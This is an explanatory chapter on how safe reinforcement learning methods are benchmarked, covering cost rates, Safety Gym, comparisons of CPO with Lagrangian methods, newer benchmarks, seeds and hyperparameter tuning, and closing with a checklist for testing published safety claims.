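A reckless agent can match a skilled one's final return, and a robot can keep its final cost return low by never leaving its dock. Neither measure includes violations during training, which matter if the robot learned in a real warehouse.

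Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, the limit is 25 per episode, and the average cost per episode falls steadily from 40 at the start of training to 20 at the end. The final policy is feasible. But the average training episode cost 30, so the cost rate is 30/1,000 = 0.03, which is above the limit of 25/1,000 = 0.025 per step.

The cost rate counts every cost, including those below the limit. Ray and colleagues argue that equal sums of costs usually correspond to equal risk. They chose a rate over a total so that people can compare runs of different lengths, but they admit that averaging over a long run can hide a bad start. If the robot in the example trained for twice as long and its cost stayed at 20, its cost rate would fall to 0.025, even though there would be just as many early violations.

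### What the cost rate hides

Very different runs can have the same cost rate. In the three runs below, it is 0.025 and the limit is again 25.

| Run | Policies over the limit | Average overshoot | Episodes over the limit | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode costs 25 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 25 |
| Policies alternate between 0 and 50 per episode | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 50 |
| One episode in 40 costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing | 0% | 0 | 2.5% | 1,000 |

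The average overshoot comes from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that simulates robots on graphics processors. It is the excess over the cost limit, averaged across training and divided by the limit, counting periods below the limit as zero. One of the methods tested, P3O, raises its penalty for as long as the agent is over the limit. On a humanoid with a speed limit, P3O finished with a cost of 19, within the cost limit of 25. But its average overshoot during training was more than 1, so the excess averaged more than 25 per episode.

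*CSPO* measures how long violations last. Its experiments divide training into epochs of 20,000 steps and count how many epochs an agent needs to get back under the limit. On the half-cheetah, PPO-Lagrangian's violations lasted 26 epochs on average, although its final cost of 24.6 looks fine. With a PID multiplier, they lasted 9 epochs on average.

Rare severe episodes don't show up in any figure based on average costs, so the designer has to record the share of episodes over the limit and either the cost of the worst episode or the average cost of the worst few percent. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* also reports how much the share of costly episodes varies in the second half of training. For CPO on the point robot's goal task, the standard deviation was 3.1 percentage points around an average of 6%, so the risk depended heavily on when training stopped. The standard deviation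 for the paper's own method was 0.6 points.

### Safety Gym

Before 2019, researchers compared methods on different tasks and often judged safety by looking at cost curves. Safety Gym gave them a common set of tasks. Its three simulated robots are Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be given one of three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of highlighted buttons, or pushing a box to a series of goals.

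The rooms contain up to five kinds of unsafe element: hazardous areas on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, buttons that are currently wrong, and moving objects called gremlins. Level 1 rooms have some of these and level 2 rooms have many, which gives 18 constrained environments. Nine level 0 environments have none, so researchers can check whether an agent can learn the task at all. The layout changes randomly at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a path.

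Ray and colleagues set the cost limit to 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. They rank every agent within the limit above every agent over it. Between two agents within the limit, one is better if it improves on either the return or the cost rate and is at least as good on the other.

The table gives their averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO trained without any cost. A violation of 0.5, for example, means the final cost exceeded the limit by half as much as PPO's did.

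| Method | Violation | Return | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.646 |

TRPO is the unconstrained trust-region method that CPO extends. In an environment where PPO incurs a cost of 100 per episode, these violations would mean a final cost of about 27 for PPO-Lagrangian, 26 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 69 for CPO. The two Lagrangian methods were therefore close to full compliance, especially since a cost below the limit counts as zero violation and can't offset small excesses elsewhere.

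The ranking rule puts CPO last among the constrained methods. This is reasonable if the limit is a real requirement, but it discards useful information. On the Point robot, CPO earned as much reward as PPO while removing about 65% of PPO's excess cost, yet the rule ranks this result below that of a robot that never moves.

### Why CPO's results changed

These results contradict the 2017 experiments, in which CPO kept closer to the cost limit than the primal-dual method it was compared with. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". Joshua Achiam was the first author of the CPO paper and also an author of the benchmark, so bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), he writes that Safety Gym revealed CPO's limitations and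 inspired the later work on PID control.

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the failure predictor that gave CPO a safety margin in 2017, but this probably explains only part of the gap, because CPO came close to the limit without it.

A third likely cause is that CPO recalculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, so if it consistently underestimates the cost, it can repeat the same error each time. A Lagrangian multiplier accumulates the measured excess, so it eventually compensates for a steady error from any source.

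More recent results don't support the conclusion that CPO generally performs poorly. *CSPO* compared the methods on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, again with a limit of 25.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | return 21.8, cost 22.0 | return 22.6, cost 26.9 |
| Point robot, buttons | return 9.1, cost 24.1 | return 7.0, cost 25.0 |
| Car, goal | return 27.7, cost 26.8 | return 26.7, cost 27.4 |
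| Car, buttons | return 0.5, cost 25.8 | return 0.9, cost 33.3 |

CPO still has the higher cost in every row, but only the last difference is large. These experiments used different code and networks with 64 units per layer instead of 256, so it's unclear what narrowed the gap.

In the experiments of *SteinGate* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian both stayed above the cost limit for sustained periods, contrary to the 2019 finding that Lagrangian methods enforce constraints more or less reliably. The 2019 result is best read as evidence about the particular implementations and tasks tested.

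### What the lost return means

PPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.24 means it lost about three quarters of PPO's return. The limit makes part of such a loss unavoidable. The delivery robot earns 10 without a limit and at most 7.2 with one, so even a perfect method would score 0.72. The rest of the loss comes from failing to find the best feasible policy. Nobody knows the best feasible return in Safety Gym, so we can't separate the two parts exactly, but the results for each robot give a good indication of the split.

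| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian return | CPO return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 |
| Doggo | 0.000 | 0.054 | 0.552 |

Doggo learned to walk when it trained without costs, but with a Lagrange multiplier it earned almost no return. At least part of this must be a failure to learn, because a robot that can walk should be able to cross some of the level 1 rooms safely. Excluding Doggo raises the average returns to 0.36 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.47 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

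TRPO-Lagrangian's return also fell in more crowded rooms, from 0.509 at level 1 to 0.153 at level 2. The limit must account for some of this fall, since a safe path through a crowded room is longer.

### Newer benchmarks

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO differ in how they improve the reward as well as in how they handle the cost, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the same underlying method (TRPO), network size and training procedure for every algorithm, so differences in the results should come from the safety component. It also extends Safety Gym with drones, robot arms and tasks such as chasing and defending.

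Safety-Gymnasium kept the navigation tasks and added tasks in which robots run under speed limits. Using one library for every algorithm, as *CSPO* did with OmniSafe, removes one source of confusion, but the library's default settings may suit some methods better than others.

*HASARD* (2025) tests agents that see their surroundings through a camera in a first-person game. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the cost limit but often had the lowest reward, while the version with a PID multiplier met the limits consistently and most often performed best. In *CSPO*'s navigation tasks, however, the PID version earned some of the lowest returns.

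*CRAX* covers eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained methods, not including CPO, for 500 million steps with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25. The full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken almost a year in Safety-Gymnasium. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 23 of the 24 environments, more than any other method, but had the highest return among methods that met the limit in only two. P3O met the limit in 71% of environments and had the highest such return in eight.

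These counts depend on a sharp cutoff. On the easiest goal task, FOCOPS, another first-order method that limits the size of its updates, earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1. PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9 and was counted as the winner. Most designers wouldn't care about a difference of 0.2 in cost, and it could easily be noise.

### How the limit, the seeds and the tuning change rankings

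Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15 and 35. It adapted to both, but tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the return more than loosening it to 35 raised the return. The best feasible return follows the same pattern in theory, because it is a concave function of the limit.

Very small cost limits can reverse the ranking of methods. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) set the limit to 0.5 on a group of simple tasks. In two of them, CPO found the optimal policy while roughly meeting the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge, probably because its multiplier adapted too slowly. In four others, neither method converged within a million steps. The averages come from only three runs.

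*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to 0 for ten existing methods and scores them by the probability that an episode is safe. This is a fair test of whether they can rule out violations, but a poor guide to how they perform when some cost is allowed. The researchers also left these methods at their library's default settings, which may not suit a limit of 0.

To find out how many runs a comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds on the eight easiest environments. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score. It fell to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five, and further seeds narrowed it much less. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so a narrow interval from three seeds doesn't guarantee an accurate result.

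The 2019 averages are more reliable than three seeds might suggest, because they cover 18 environments, for a total of 54 runs per method. The results for individual environments are much less certain. An average over seeds can also hide failures. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, worst-case CPO averaged exactly its 2% threshold on the icy lake, but only about half of its seeds met the threshold.

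The most striking result in *CRAX* comes from changing PPO's clip parameter, a setting unrelated to safety. This parameter controls how far the action probabilities can usefully move in one update. The table shows the effect of lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 in the easiest pushing task.

| Method | Return with clip 0.3 | Return with clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PID multiplier | 31.4 | 81.4 |
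| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |

FOCOPS doesn't use this parameter and earned 50.3 with its standard settings, so it went from first place to last. Costs stayed within about one unit of the limit throughout. These runs used only three seeds, but luck probably doesn't explain a two- to threefold improvement in three methods. The main results in *CRAX* use a clip of 0.3, so its ranking for this task reflects the default settings more than the methods. Ray and colleagues tuned their methods by hand and warned that their results don't show the best each could do.

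### Whether the gap in return has closed

The results from *CRAX* allow a rough comparison with those from 2019. The table gives the highest return of any constrained method that met the cost limit, as a percentage of unconstrained PPO's return.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 94% | 218% |
| Point robot, pushing | 100% | 82% |
| Point robot, circle | 90% | 45% |
| Robot arm, reaching | 86% | 61% |
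| Six-legged robot, feet off the ground | 99% | under 1% |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 45% | 35% |
| Walker, hazards on the path | PPO met the limit | 39% |
| Humanoid, low ceiling | PPO met the limit | 71% |

At level 1, the gap has nearly closed in four of the six tasks where PPO exceeds the limit, but at level 3 it is still wide in most tasks. At level 3, the six-legged robot is allowed to touch the ground with only two feet, and every method that met the limit ended up with almost no reward and almost no cost. Some of the humanoid's lost reward is unavoidable because its reward depends on its speed.

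These figures are inflated because they use the best method for each task, chosen after seeing the results. PPO-Lagrangian alone averages 69% of PPO's return at level 1 and 24% at level 3. The 24% happens to match its 2019 score, although the tasks are different and training lasted at least five times as long.

PPO is also an imperfect baseline. An unconstrained agent could use any policy that a constrained one finds, so a feasible return of 218% of PPO's means that PPO fell far short of the best possible return in that task. Likewise, FOCOPS's 100% for pushing is relative to PPO's 64.5, but three constrained methods reached about 81 after the change to the clip parameter.

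All of these agents received measurements such as their joint positions or the distance to hazards. Tomilin and colleagues instead gave camera images to four methods, including unconstrained PPO. In five of the eight tasks, none of the methods learned a meaningful policy. In the other three, returns were lower and the cost limit was harder to meet.

### Checking a published claim

A reader can test most claims that a method is safe with six questions.

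- What was the limit, and did it make a difference? If unconstrained PPO already meets it, the comparison is only about reward.
- Does the limit apply to the average or to every episode? For an average, look for the share of episodes over the limit and the cost of the worst ones.
- Do the figures describe training or the final policy? Papers can be unclear about this. The main text of *CRAX* describes its scores as averages over 128 evaluation episodes, while an appendix attributes them to training episodes.
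- How many seeds were there, and how many of them met the limit? With fewer than five, small differences between methods mean little.
- Did the researchers tune the other methods as carefully as their own, including settings unrelated to safety? A table of default settings suggests that they didn't.
- Did they test the policy outside its training layouts? Safety Gym draws a new layout for every episode, but always from the same distribution. A stronger test is to freeze a policy trained in level 1 rooms and measure its cost in level 2 rooms, or with starting positions that it never met in training.
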